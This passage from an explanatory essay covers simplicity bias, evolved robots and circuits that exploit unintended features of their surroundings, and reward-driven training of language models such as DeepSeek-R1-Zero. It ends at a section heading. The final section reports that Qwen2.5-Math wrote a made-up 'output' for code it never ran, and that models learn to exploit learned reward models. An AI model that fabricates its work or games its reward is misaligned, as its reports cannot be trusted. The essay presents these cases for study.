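For an idealised universal computer, a theorem makes this exact: the probability of an output is $2^{-K(x)}$, up to a constant factor. Most real systems are not universal computers, and no general method can compute $K(x)$. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a weaker version for systems that turn discrete inputs into discrete outputs:

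$$P(x) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(x) - b}$$

Here $P(x)$ is the probability that a random input produces output $x$, and $\tilde K(x)$ is an estimate of the output's complexity, usually based on how much a compression program can shorten it. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the system but not on the output. The formula gives an upper limit on $P(x)$ that falls exponentially as complexity rises, a pattern called *simplicity bias*.

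They tested it on RNA, a chain of four kinds of chemical letter that folds back on itself. For chains of 55 letters, half of all sequences fold into fewer than 0.1% of the possible shapes. They estimated $a$ at 0.32, so ten extra units of complexity lower the ceiling by a factor of about nine. The same pattern appeared in models of the body clock and financial trading, and in a set of rules for drawing plants.

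The formula gives only an upper bound on an output's probability, so a simple output can still be rare. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* shows that the outputs furthest below this bound come from unusually simple inputs. Most input strings are not simple, so these outputs can't make up much of the total probability.

The derivation requires many outputs, far more inputs than outputs, and a nonlinear system. The system must also not produce many outputs that only look complex, such as the digits of π, which a short program can generate but a compression program can't shorten. Most importantly, the rule connecting inputs to outputs must itself be simple. Dingle and colleagues deliberately broke this condition with a rule built from a 32 × 32 grid of random plus and minus ones. More than half of the inputs still led to fewer than 0.1% of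 the outputs, but these common outputs were no simpler than the rest. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* describes the question of which systems show simplicity bias as still open.

That random grid illustrates the general objection that simplicity depends on the encoding. Switching between universal programming languages changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for very long strings. For a small controller, though, that amount could exceed the difference in complexity between two solutions.

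The 20-bit example shows how easily this can reverse the result. If we add three bits at the front and let the pattern 111 produce the 12-bit solution whatever bits follow, that more complicated solution now fills just over 1/8 of the space, while the five-bit solution fills about 1/37. A programming language with a built-in command for mapping a room has much the same effect on a search for robot controllers. Training on human text may well do something similar for a language model.

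### Frequent solutions arrive first

Evolution starts from existing strings rather than sampling them at random, and selection acts on whatever mutation produces. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, studied whether differences in frequency still matter under these conditions. They simulated 1,000 RNA molecules, each 12 letters long, that all started with the same folded shape. Two other shapes, one common and one rare, were fitter. Averaged over all the sequences that fold into the starting shape, a mutation led to the common shape 6.7% of the time and to the rare one 0.15% of the time, a ratio of about 45 to 1.

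The common shape was much more likely to take over the population, even when the rare one was considerably fitter. It appeared earlier and more often, and no single mutation led from one shape to the other. In many runs, the common shape had taken over before the rare one could spread.

Their theory gives the typical waiting time. In a varied population of $N$ molecules, each with $L$ letters that mutate at rate $\mu$, the median time until a shape first appears is

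$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{N L \mu \phi}$$

generations, where $\phi$ is the probability that a mutation leads to that shape. If $\phi$ is a thousand times smaller, the wait is a thousand times longer. In simulations with 20-letter RNA, the most frequent shapes appeared after about 1,000 generations. After two billion generations, more than 42% of the shapes within one mutation of the starting shape's sequences had still not appeared.

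These results concern frequency, and a frequent solution need not be simple. Johnston and colleagues connected frequency with simplicity in an experiment that also uses a very clean implicit performance measure. They evolved sets of square tiles with sticky edges that assemble themselves into larger shapes. The score depended only on the number of tiles in the finished shape, with 16 the best. All 13,079,255 possible 16-tile shapes earned the top score.

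Of these, 17 have the highest degrees of symmetry. They make up about one in 770,000 of the possible shapes but about 30% of the shapes that took over in the simulations. A symmetric shape can use the same joint many times, so it needs fewer kinds of sticky edge, and fewer parts of the genome must have exact values. In this system, shapes with short descriptions therefore also need few exact settings. But about 70% of the outcomes were less symmetric, so predicting that one of the most symmetric shapes would take over would usually be wrong.

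The evidence from nature supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret, because natural selection also acts on what the shapes do. Among 34,287 known protein complexes, the common arrangements tend to be symmetric and to need few kinds of joint. For natural RNA of 30 letters, Johnston and colleagues found 17,603 different shapes out of about three million possible ones. The frequencies of these shapes correlated at 0.71 with the frequencies from random sampling. For chains of 100 letters, with the shapes described more coarsely, the correlation was 0.92. *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace* gives an estimate of more than 50 orders of magnitude for the difference in frequency between the most and least common shapes at that length.

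Johnston and colleagues attribute the symmetry of protein complexes mainly to bias in what mutation produces. They concede that the close numerical match between their tiles and real proteins is probably partly luck. They also expect the bias to be weaker for traits that depend on many genes, where selection already has plenty of variation to act on.

### Simple functions in neural networks

Neural networks with far more weights than training examples can fit those examples in a huge number of ways, most of which would fail on new examples. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied why training usually finds one that works. Their main test used functions with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, so there are $2^{128}$, or about $3\times10^{38}$, possible functions. They measured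 a function's complexity by compressing the list of its 128 outputs.

First, the researchers set the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. This estimates the *prior*, which is how likely each solution is before the score has any effect. Simple functions were exponentially more likely than complex ones. The strength of this bias depended on the spread of the random weights, so the researchers could compare a strongly biased network (spread 1) with a more weakly biased one (spread 8).

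They then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until every answer was right, and tested them on the other 64. About $2\times10^{19}$ functions fit the training half perfectly, so they all had the same training score. A learner that picked one of these functions at random did no better than chance on the test half. When the target function was fairly simple, the strongly biased network made far fewer mistakes than the weakly biased one. It typically learned a function even simpler than the target, while the weakly biased network typically learned one that was too complex. For very complex targets, both did badly.

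Even in the weakly biased network, with spread 8, the simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function. This wasn't enough, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. In the strongly biased network, the probability of each function roughly halves with each extra bit. The two trends nearly cancel, so before training the network is about equally likely to compute a function at each level of complexity. A slightly weaker bias leaves complex functions in the majority, as the 1,000 complicated solutions were in the 20-bit example.

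Changing the spread of the weights could also change how well a network trains, so the comparison alone doesn't isolate the effect of simplicity. It helps that Mingard and colleagues also predicted the main trends in the complexity of the trained networks' solutions from the prior and the fit to the data, without modelling the training algorithm. Weakening the bias toward simplicity also led to more errors on photographs and handwritten digits, but those networks were too large for the full calculation.

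### Good solutions without gradient descent

If the prior mostly determines which solution is found, then even a crude search should find solutions that work on new examples. *Loss landscape is all you need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tests a method called guess and check, which draws every weight at random between −1 and 1 and repeats this until the network labels every training image correctly. The network had over 10,000 weights and had to tell two classes of image apart after seeing between 2 and 32 examples. A network of this size can label every training image correctly and still misclassify 10,000 test images.

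Guess and check did about as well on new images as gradient descent, but only when the networks being compared had the same training loss. This measure keeps falling as a network separates the classes more clearly, even after all its answers are right. Without this matching, gradient descent did much better, because random guesses rarely reach a low loss. The experiment therefore supports the idea that good solutions take up much of the space, but it also shows that gradient descent is important for reaching a low loss. Guessing becomes hopeless as the number of examples grows, so nobody can repeat the test directly at the scale of a modern model.

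Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a result about the same kind of random choice. Take a large network of width $W$ and depth $D$, and choose at random from all the weight settings that fit $n$ training examples. If a small network of width $w$ and depth $d$ could also have produced the data, then with high probability the share of new examples that the large network gets wrong is at most about

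$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n}$$

up to constant and logarithmic factors. The number of weights in the large network grows with the square of $W$, but this bound grows only with $W$ itself. One can build the small network into the large one in many ways while leaving most of the other weights considerable freedom, so the settings that behave like the small network fill far more of the space than those that fit the data but fail elsewhere. This is the 20-bit counting argument with continuous weights.

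In matrix factorisation, however, a common test case for theories of neural networks, guess and check provably gets worse as the network gets wider and can do worse than gradient descent. It improves as the network gets deeper.

### Long programs with simple behaviour

In genetic programming, which evolves computer programs directly, programs often grow much longer without getting much better, a problem researchers call *bloat*. This seems at first to contradict the tendency to keep simple solutions, but much of the extra code has no effect on the result.

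Simple solutions are often kept at least partly because many different strings can encode the same one. Suppose strings can be 5 to 20 bits long and a solution's behaviour depends only on its first five bits. Then 65,535 strings produce the same five-bit solution. About half of them are the full 20 bits long, and only one has no padding after the first five bits. Random choice among these strings would nearly always give a long program with a simple behaviour. Padding can also protect a program when the algorithm swaps pieces of code between parent programs, because changing code that does nothing is harmless.

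The evidence that selection favours simple solutions concerns the behaviour they produce and the number of settings that have to be exact. Selection doesn't generally favour small programs or networks. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) reports an experiment in which the network that did best on new data had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the training data.

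### Solutions that are too simple

A bias towards simple solutions can also lower a learner's score. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 207 people to sort pictures of eight bugs into "good" and "bad". The bugs differed in three features, and a rule based on one feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six of the eight. The researchers also trained a small neural network on each person's exact sequence of trials.

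In the group that saw rules and exceptions in a steady mixture, 48% of people were using only the simple rule by the third of five blocks of training, and 25% had also learned the exceptions. At the final test, 30% of the people and 40% of the networks still used only the simple rule. When the exceptions became rarer during training, these figures rose to 57% and 58%. The researchers chose the networks' settings to match human accuracy, so the similarity between the percentages is less impressive than it looks. Still, both kinds of learner often relied on one input when using all three would have earned a higher score, so calling their approach the "simplest effective solution" is too generous.

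A network's reliance on a simple rule is harder to notice when that rule is enough for a perfect training score. In 2020, Harshay Shah and colleagues trained networks on images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, where either half was enough to predict the label. The networks relied almost entirely on the digit, so accuracy fell to about chance when the researchers randomised the digits. The training score could have been just as high if the networks had used the photograph, or both halves.

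*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends being suspicious when a simple solution appears to solve a problem that people have struggled with for decades, because the solution may depend on a superficial pattern that happens to hold in both the training and test data. This advice is sensible for tasks like recognising objects in photographs, but less so for a task that has a simple solution.

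In 2025, Damien Teney and colleagues tested whether simplicity bias is always useful by using an algorithm to search for better activation functions, the small formulas that each unit applies to its input. For image classification, the search found functions close to the standard ones. For some other tasks, including ones with misleading shortcuts, it found functions that favour more complex solutions and perform better. So the amount of simplicity bias that helps depends on the task, and the amount in current networks is partly a design choice.

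### Which kinds of simplicity the evidence supports

The claim that kept solutions are simple is best supported when "simple" means that few settings have to be exact. When the search is close to random, this follows from counting, because more combinations of settings produce such a solution. The evolved tiles and Madhow and Wang's proof extend the result to more realistic cases. The next best supported meaning is that the behaviour has a short description. RNA and small networks provide good evidence for this, but only where the encoding is itself simple. "Simple" can also mean that a solution uses few inputs, which is how learners often behave early in training, and some never come to use more.

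There is hardly any evidence about whether training favours short computations. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't account for running time. In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "speed prior" that also penalises slow programs, but as a way to make predictions, not as a finding about what training selects. Johnston and colleagues leave open how simplicity bias changes in systems that need long computations. Mingard and colleagues' measure records only a network's outputs, so two networks with identical outputs count as the same function, however differently they compute them. These results therefore can't settle which internal process, let alone which motive, produces a given behaviour.

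A solution that needs only a small change from the starting policy can be kept over solutions that are simpler in other ways. In Schaper and Louis's simulations of 20-letter RNA, about three quarters of the other shapes could be reached from the starting shape by a single mutation. The remaining quarter could not, though some of them were common in the space as a whole. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* accounts for the starting point by measuring how much extra information is needed to describe the new shape once the old one is known. By that measure, a long and elaborate solution can be close to the starting policy if training begins with most of it already in place.

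Among solutions that score equally well, training tends to keep one that is common in the encoding and easy to reach from the starting point. This is more accurate than saying that selection finds the simplest effective solution. When the encoding is simple and the start is random, the solution that is kept is often simple too. A pretrained language model has neither a simple encoding nor a random start, so the shortest solution on paper may not predict well what it will learn.

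## What evolved robots and circuits did when only success was scored

Much of the case for simple solutions comes from experiments with small robots in the 1990s. Floreano and Urzelai wrote that evolved controllers often find "surprisingly simple" solutions, which rely on unexpected *invariants*, or constant relationships between the robot and its surroundings. They cited two experiments, one with a robot that told shapes apart and one with robots that searched for a hidden place as laboratory rats do.

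### Robots that needed little information

Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1994), in *Seeing the Light*, evolved controllers for a robot that hung from a moving frame and viewed the room through a camera. The controller received only three numbers from the image, each the average brightness of one circular patch on a scale from 0 to 15. Evolution set the size and position of the patches and the wiring of the network. Two white paper shapes, a triangle and a rectangle, hung on one wall, both 21 cm wide and 29.5 cm high.

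A program sampled the robot's position 20 times per run. It gave points for closeness to the triangle, tripled them when the robot was inside a zone around the triangle, and deducted points when it was inside a similar zone around the rectangle. The score therefore depended only on where the robot was, not on how it used its camera.

The best controller used only two of the three patches. The robot drove straight ahead when the second patch was bright and the first was dark, and turned in every other case. It often started towards the edge of the rectangle, but on the way both patches filled with white and it turned away. When both patches began to fill with white near the triangle, a slight turn was enough to darken the first one again, because of how the patches lay against the triangle's outline, and the robot kept going. The rule only has to separate these two shapes at these sizes in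 this room, and nothing in the controller represents a triangle.

Although the score covered only results, this controller descended from one that Harvey and colleagues had picked by eye. In an earlier, easier task, reaching a wall covered in white paper, two runs from random populations made little progress in 15 generations. Harvey and colleagues then looked through a random population, where the scores were mostly noise, and chose a controller whose movement changed when the white target came into view. They filled the population with copies of it and evolved them first on the large target, then on a small one, and then on the two shapes.

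Psychologists have disputed how rats return to a place they have learned. A common explanation is that they use an internal representation of the room's geometry. *Evolutionary Robots* (Floreano and Urzelai, 2000) describes how Orazio Miglino and Henrik Lund evolved Khepera robots in the same conditions that experimenters had used for rats. The robots matched the rats' performance with simple sequences of sensing and moving. Because of the layout of long and short walls, certain turns made a robot likely to reach the target wherever it had started.

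A simpler rule than theirs shows how walls can guide a robot to particular corners. A robot that starts in the middle of a room twice as long as it is wide and heads in a random direction will meet a long wall about 70% of the time. If it always turns left on contact and follows the wall, each long wall leads it to one of two diagonally opposite corners, so it favours those corners without measuring anything.

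Floreano and Urzelai warn against concluding that rats navigate this way. The robots do show that a rat's success rate alone can't establish that it has a map. Miglino and Lund (2001) later took up the question in *Do rats need euclidean cognitive maps of the environmental shape?* In *Visuospatial navigation from the bottom-up*, Govoni and Romanczuk (2024) showed that an agent can solve an open-field navigation task by acting directly on what is in view, though researchers often assume the task requires a map.

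In a third experiment, the robot solved the task mostly through its own movement. Nolfi's *Behavior and Cognition as a Complex Adaptive System* describes a Khepera robot in a walled arena of 60 × 35 cm with one cylinder at a random spot. The score was the time the robot spent close to the cylinder. A designer would probably divide the task into exploring, deciding whether an obstacle is a wall or a cylinder, and then approaching or avoiding it. The decision is hard because the robot's eight infrared sensors give largely overlapping readings near walls and cylinders.

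In every repetition of the experiment, the evolved robots avoided walls and oscillated beside the cylinder. Nolfi sums up their reactions in four rules: turn left if the right sensors are active, turn right if the left sensors are active, back up if the front sensors are active, and otherwise go forward. Beside a cylinder, a left turn changes the sensor readings so that the robot next turns right, then left again, and it stays where it is. Beside a wall, the readings after a left turn trigger another left turn, until the robot faces open floor and drives off. The same rules therefore produce different behaviour at walls and cylinders, and no part of the controller has to classify the objects.

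Floreano and Urzelai report a similar trick in robots that had to pick up ping-pong balls. Their front sensors were too coarse to distinguish balls from walls. The best robots drove backwards until they detected something and then rotated on the spot, which swept the object across several neighbouring sensors. The combined readings were enough to identify it.

### Circuits that used whatever the hardware offered

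The robots had only the sensors that people had given them, but electronic circuits evolved on real hardware could use any of its physical properties, including many that engineers try to suppress.

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a reconfigurable chip whose cells can each act as a small logic gate. A string of 1,800 bits set the functions and connections of a 10 × 10 block of cells. The task was to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, ideally by holding the output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Thompson allowed no clock or external timing components, though an engineer would normally add one or the other. Each cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, and one cycle of the slower tone lasts more than 200,000 times as long.

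Each circuit received five half-second bursts of each tone, in random order. Its score was

$$F = \frac{1}{10}\left|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t\,\right|$$

where $i_t$ is the output voltage added up over burst $t$, and $S_1$ and $S_{10}$ are the sets of 1 kHz and 10 kHz bursts. The score rises as the average outputs for the two tones move apart. It ignores the layout of the circuit and doesn't specify which tone should give the high output. In fact, the best circuits switched from one arrangement to the other partway through the run.

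Earlier attempts at scoring checked only whether the output was above or below the logic threshold, and they failed because they gave no credit for small improvements. Thompson also had to set the constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ so that a circuit that copied its input to its output would score zero. With both constants at 1, small measurement effects raised the scores of such circuits enough that the search got stuck on them.

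No circuit in the first generation of 50 could do the task. After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit did it without visible error. The run took two to three weeks.

A program searched for the working parts by fixing the outputs of randomly chosen cells at constant values and keeping each change that left the score intact. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of these had no connected path to the circuit's output, yet fixing them made the circuit perform worse. Fixing one of them did severe damage, although none of its neighbours used the fixed output. Thompson suggested that such cells act through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling. Later tests showed that they lie on or beside the paths of signals whose exact delays matter.

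The same tests made it harder to explain how the circuit measures time. Its feedback loops settle into a fixed state within about 20 nanoseconds of the input going high and show no activity until the input goes low again. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input going low, the output reflects how long the pulse lasted. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell mention parasitic capacitance, the unintended storage of charge in a circuit, as a possible explanation.

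Their own experiment used ten transistors on a board of programmable switches. The task was to produce a steady oscillation at 25 kHz without capacitors, the components that usually supply the timing. Transistors start to oscillate only under precise conditions, which random circuits almost never meet, so Layzell's first attempts, which rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of an oscillation, failed. The later score also gave credit for any output at all:

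$$F = a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\bigl(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\bigr)$$

Here $a$ is the average amplitude, $f$ is the average frequency over 20 samples, $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest samples, and $k$ is a constant. Below 60 Hz, only $a$ counted. A circuit that produced high-amplitude noise therefore scored better than a silent one, which gave evolution a starting point.

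Half of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate stably. They amplified radio waves from nearby computers, and the signal was steady enough over the two milliseconds of sampling to be scored as an oscillation. The board's printed wiring acted as the aerial and was connected to an open switch with very high resistance. These circuits were so sensitive to electric fields that in many of them the output voltage rose when somebody brought a hand close.

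The genuine oscillators also used their surroundings. Some stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In Layzell's earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope that measured them as a path to ground and failed without it.

### Whether these solutions are simple

The robots' solutions use few inputs and little computation, so they are simple in two of the senses distinguished earlier. Nolfi's four rules are also a short description of the strategy, but they leave out how sharply the robot turns for a given reading. The turns have to be fairly exact to keep the robot beside the cylinder, because small differences add up over many reactions.

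Thompson's circuit may be small partly because algorithms of this kind, as Thompson points out, tend to favour circuits that mutations seldom damage. A circuit with few working cells would have the same advantage as the five-bit solution in the 20-bit example.

The circuit is hard to call simple if that means easy to understand. Engineers keep their designs manageable by dividing them into parts and restricting how the parts interact, but the score did not reward this. Here too, the length of the description depends on the encoding. The 1,800 bits are a short description only because they leave out the physical properties of the silicon, which also shape the circuit's behaviour. Simulations of the same wiring never reproduced that behaviour, and neither did a copy built from separate small chips.

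These experiments are weaker evidence for a general rule than their fame suggests. A robot with three brightness readings or eight short-range sensors can do little that is elaborate. Researchers also tend to write about the solutions that surprised them, and nobody has counted the dull or complicated ones. Floreano and Urzelai themselves note that evolution can produce controllers that do more than react.

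One of Nolfi's other examples supports them. Gigliotta and Nolfi trained a robot to circulate through a small maze and signal when it returned to the place where it had earlier found a black disk. Immediate reactions can't solve this task, since the disk is no longer there. The evolved robot had two internal neurons whose joint state cycled as the robot went round, with different states for different places. Evolution had produced something like a map, as the task required.

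The designers' choice of network can affect a robot's behaviour as much as the task does. In *Implicit Fitness Functions for Evolving a Drawing Robot*, Bird, Husbands and colleagues scored simulated robots on how many scattered "food" particles their pen lines crossed, regardless of the lines' shape. Networks of 40 neurons drew fans of curves shaped like orange segments, whereas networks of 20 neurons usually drew loops. With a more realistic motor model, the larger networks drew circles and the smaller ones drew spirals.

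### When the surroundings change

A solution that relies on a constant feature of its environment stops working when that feature changes. Harvey and colleagues found that controllers evolved in daylight did badly at night under artificial light, and those evolved at night did badly in daylight. Each controller's test lasted about three minutes, so none had experienced the change in lighting. Some controllers from the small-target task depended on other features of the room, and from new starting positions they chased reflections on the walls.

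Thompson's circuit worked across the 10 °C range that had occurred during evolution, but its output became unsteady outside that range. Moving the final population to another part of the same chip lowered the best circuit's score by about 7%. But another member of the population scored within 0.1% of perfect in the new position, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance.

The best controller for the small target worked outside its training setting. It coped with other starting points and with targets of different sizes and shapes, and it could even follow a moving cylinder. It had evolved under the same kind of score as the robots that chased reflections, so the difference between them can't be due to the score.

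Floreano and Urzelai tested the problem directly with their light-switching controllers, using two kinds of connection between neurons. The evolved string set the strength of each *fixed* connection, which stayed the same throughout the robot's run. *Adaptive* connections began each run with small random strengths, which changed every 100 milliseconds according to one of four rules. One rule, for example, strengthened a connection when the neurons at both ends were active together. For these connections, the string specified only which rule applied, how fast it worked, and whether a neuron's signal excited or inhibited others.

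On the small Khepera, the best fixed controller always drove in the same looping path, with some attraction to the stripe and the light. Floreano and Urzelai call this behaviour minimalist, and it depended on the geometry of the arena. The best adaptive controller drove straight to the switch, changed its behaviour when the lamp came on, and went to the light. It scored higher than the fixed controller, whose behaviour was simpler. Adaptive controllers needed about 40 generations to reach the level that fixed ones reached after more than 100.

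The researchers then took both kinds of controller evolved for the Khepera and put them into the Koala, a larger robot with six wheels and longer-range infrared sensors. The table gives the average score of one controller of each kind over ten tests.

| Connections | Khepera | Koala |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.499 | 0.322 |
| Fixed | 0.302 | 0.071 |

The adaptive controller still approached the switch and then the light. The fixed one spiralled around the arena without heading for either and scored only when it happened to pass over the right places. In several other tests, fixed controllers got stuck against the walls.

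Floreano and Urzelai write that the transfer did not affect the adaptive controllers. That is hard to accept given their own averages, although scores from two robots in two arenas are not strictly comparable. Comparing the two kinds of controller on the Koala is more informative. The adaptive controller scored about four and a half times as much as the other, but the comparison used only one controller of each kind, so the exact ratio means little.

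The advantage probably comes from the random starting strengths. A controller that begins every run with different connection strengths can't inherit a set tuned to one body and one arena. It has to build working connections from its sensor input, and evolution keeps the rules that do this quickly. Random disturbance alone doesn't have this effect. With continual noise added to fixed connections instead, the best controllers scored only 0.1 to 0.2 on the original task.

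### Noise and varied environments as remedies

The usual remedy is to vary the training setting, so that a solution that relies on one detail of it scores badly. In the course chapter *Evolutionary robotics*, Mattias Wahde (2007) recommends testing each controller in several situations and discusses how to combine the results. A robot that scores 0.9 in three situations and 0.1 in a fourth averages 0.7 and beats a robot that scores 0.6 in all four, but the second robot wins if the worst result counts. Harvey and colleagues used the worst of four runs for their first two tasks.

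Noise in a simulation serves the same purpose, but the amount has to be right. Wahde reports that Nick Jakobi and colleagues found the smallest gap between simulated and real Khepera robots when the simulated noise roughly matched the noise measured in reality. With too much noise, some controllers came to depend on it and did well in ways no physical robot could repeat. Similarly, a software error on the hanging robot turned one touch-sensor input into a source of random signals, and the best controller for the small target used those signals to turn.

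Thompson planned a more ambitious version for circuits, in which every candidate would be tested on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. Thompson was hopeful that general solutions would then evolve more easily than specialised ones, but conceded that no set of tests could include every combination of conditions.

Floreano and Urzelai object that both remedies require the designer to know in advance what will make a solution fail. A designer who expects changes in lighting or worn wheels can vary the lamps or the motors, but evolved solutions often rely on invariants that an outside observer hasn't noticed. Layzell had fitted high-quality power supplies and extensive filtering against mains disturbances, yet some oscillators still depended on the soldering iron.

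Adaptive connections reduce guessing because the controller adjusts to its actual body and arena. Some guessing remains because the designers choose the set of rules. Floreano and Urzelai also note that the two robots must still share characteristics such as the types of sensors and motors.

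## Language models rewarded only for correct answers

Unlike the robots and circuits, a language model has already learned from trillions of words before anyone rewards it for correct answers. The reward can be as simple as the light-switching score, so these models are a good test of how much the starting point matters when the score leaves most of the behaviour unspecified.

The main case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on problems in mathematics, coding and logic. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company began with a *base model*, which had only learned to predict text. It skipped the usual step of training on worked solutions because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried.

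### Sixteen answers to each question

Each training step used 32 questions, and the model wrote 16 answers to each. Once a program had checked them, the training algorithm, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), compared the answers to the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

This is the advantage from the policy-gradient example, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. Based on correctness alone, if four of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is right, it gets nearly +4, so a rare success has a strong effect when it appears.

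Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, point out that every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer gets the same advantage. If a correct answer contains a false start, a change of language and a sound derivation, the update favours all three, which is hitchhiking within a single answer. A habit loses this support only if it appears as often in wrong answers as in right ones.

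*Clipping* and a small penalty also limit how far the model moves. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and trained the model on them in 16 batches, so the model had already changed by the later batches. Clipping stops the algorithm from pushing a probability further once it has changed by more than a set factor since the model wrote the answers. The penalty is for moving away from a reference model, but DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps.

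The reward was the sum of two equally weighted terms, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required markers. The second term rewarded behaviour, but only where the model placed its reasoning. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these problems because it had found that models learn to exploit them.

### What the checker never reads

The reasoning can be in any language or style, and any length up to a limit. Accuracy is judged only by the final answer, so a wrong step doesn't lower the reward if the answer is right, and a good derivation with a slip in the last line gets no accuracy reward.

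Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, read the reasoning behind correct answers to questions that models solved less than 5% of the time. On a set of school mathematics problems, a model trained with correctness rewards solved 25 such questions, and 23 of them had at least one correct answer with valid reasoning. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students, four of six did. The base model had similar figures, 24 of 25 and five of six, so there is no sign that training made the reasoning worse, but a correct answer to a hard question is weak evidence of correct reasoning.

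The reward also doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is honest. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba. When asked for the distance between two points, the model writes a short Python program, followed by the program's "output", 10.816653826391969, and then the correct answer, $3\sqrt{13}$. The program was never run. The model made up the output, although it is accurate to more than a dozen decimal places. A checker that reads only the final answer would score this the same as a real calculation.

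### Longer reasoning in two languages

Over 10,400 training steps, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised accuracy to 86.7%. The model came to reason at much greater length, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other methods. At one point in training, it suddenly began using the word "wait" more often.

No term in the reward favoured length or checking. They probably spread because longer answers and answers with checking were right more often, just as speed helped the light-switching robots. DeepSeek attributes the longer reasoning "solely" to the model's own adaptation, which is too strong, because both length and accuracy jumped when the company doubled the length limit to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200. The base model had also been trained on a lot of mathematics and code, along with web pages containing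 many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says this training lets the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. So the model may well have already checked its work before reinforcement learning began.

The reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek suggests that the mixing occurred because the base model's training text was mostly in those two languages. The score did not depend on which language the model used, so it did not discourage the base model's tendency to use both.

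For the successor model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a language-consistency reward:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the reasoning}}$$

DeepSeek reports that this caused a "slight degradation" in performance, which it accepted for readability. Switching languages may have helped the model a little. Alternatively, any second reward term might have reduced accuracy slightly by competing with the first.

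The finished DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The two models' training differed in many ways besides readability, so this comparison doesn't show whether training for readability lowered the score. After DeepSeek-R1's first training step, which used a few thousand readable examples, the score was only 59.0%. It rose to 74.0% after reinforcement learning with the language reward.

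The language reward also measures only one part of readability. Reasoning written entirely in English earns full marks even if nobody can follow it.

### Rewards that ignore the right answer

If training mostly brings out habits that a model already has, it might work even with a bad reward. Shao and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which began with 49.4% accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They changed only what earned a reward of 1 in training.

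| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

The wrong answers were ones the model often gave. Shao and colleagues suggest that many were close to the truth, so rewarding them still favoured mostly sound reasoning.

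The coin-flip reward is much stranger because right and wrong answers are equally likely to earn it, so every answer's expected advantage is zero. In the Price equation, this means that every trait's expected covariance with the reward is also zero.

The model's habit of writing Python grew during training. Before training, 65% of its answers contained Python code, although it could not run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. (One table in the paper gives 35%, but only 28% fits the overall accuracy.) Under most of the rewards, the share of answers with code reached about 90% within 15 steps. Under random rewards, it rose more slowly, to as much as 95.6%. Problems on which the model switched from prose to code accounted for 58% of its average gain. With correct rewards, the share of code rose, then fell as the model's prose solutions improved.

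To test whether code caused the improvement, Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python," which alone raised accuracy to 64.4%. In another test, they gave no reward to any answer containing Python. The reward for boxed answers stopped improving accuracy, but the reward for wrong answers still improved it on MATH-500. Writing code was therefore an important habit, but probably not the only one that training amplified.

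Spurious rewards affected models without this useful habit differently. Meta's Llama 3 models and the Allen Institute's OLMo2-7B wrote no code, and the rewards improved them little or made them worse. Forcing one of the Llama models to begin with Python lowered its accuracy by 21.6 points. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B already used code in 92% of its answers but was more accurate without it, and almost all of its gain came from dropping code.

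### Why random rewards might work

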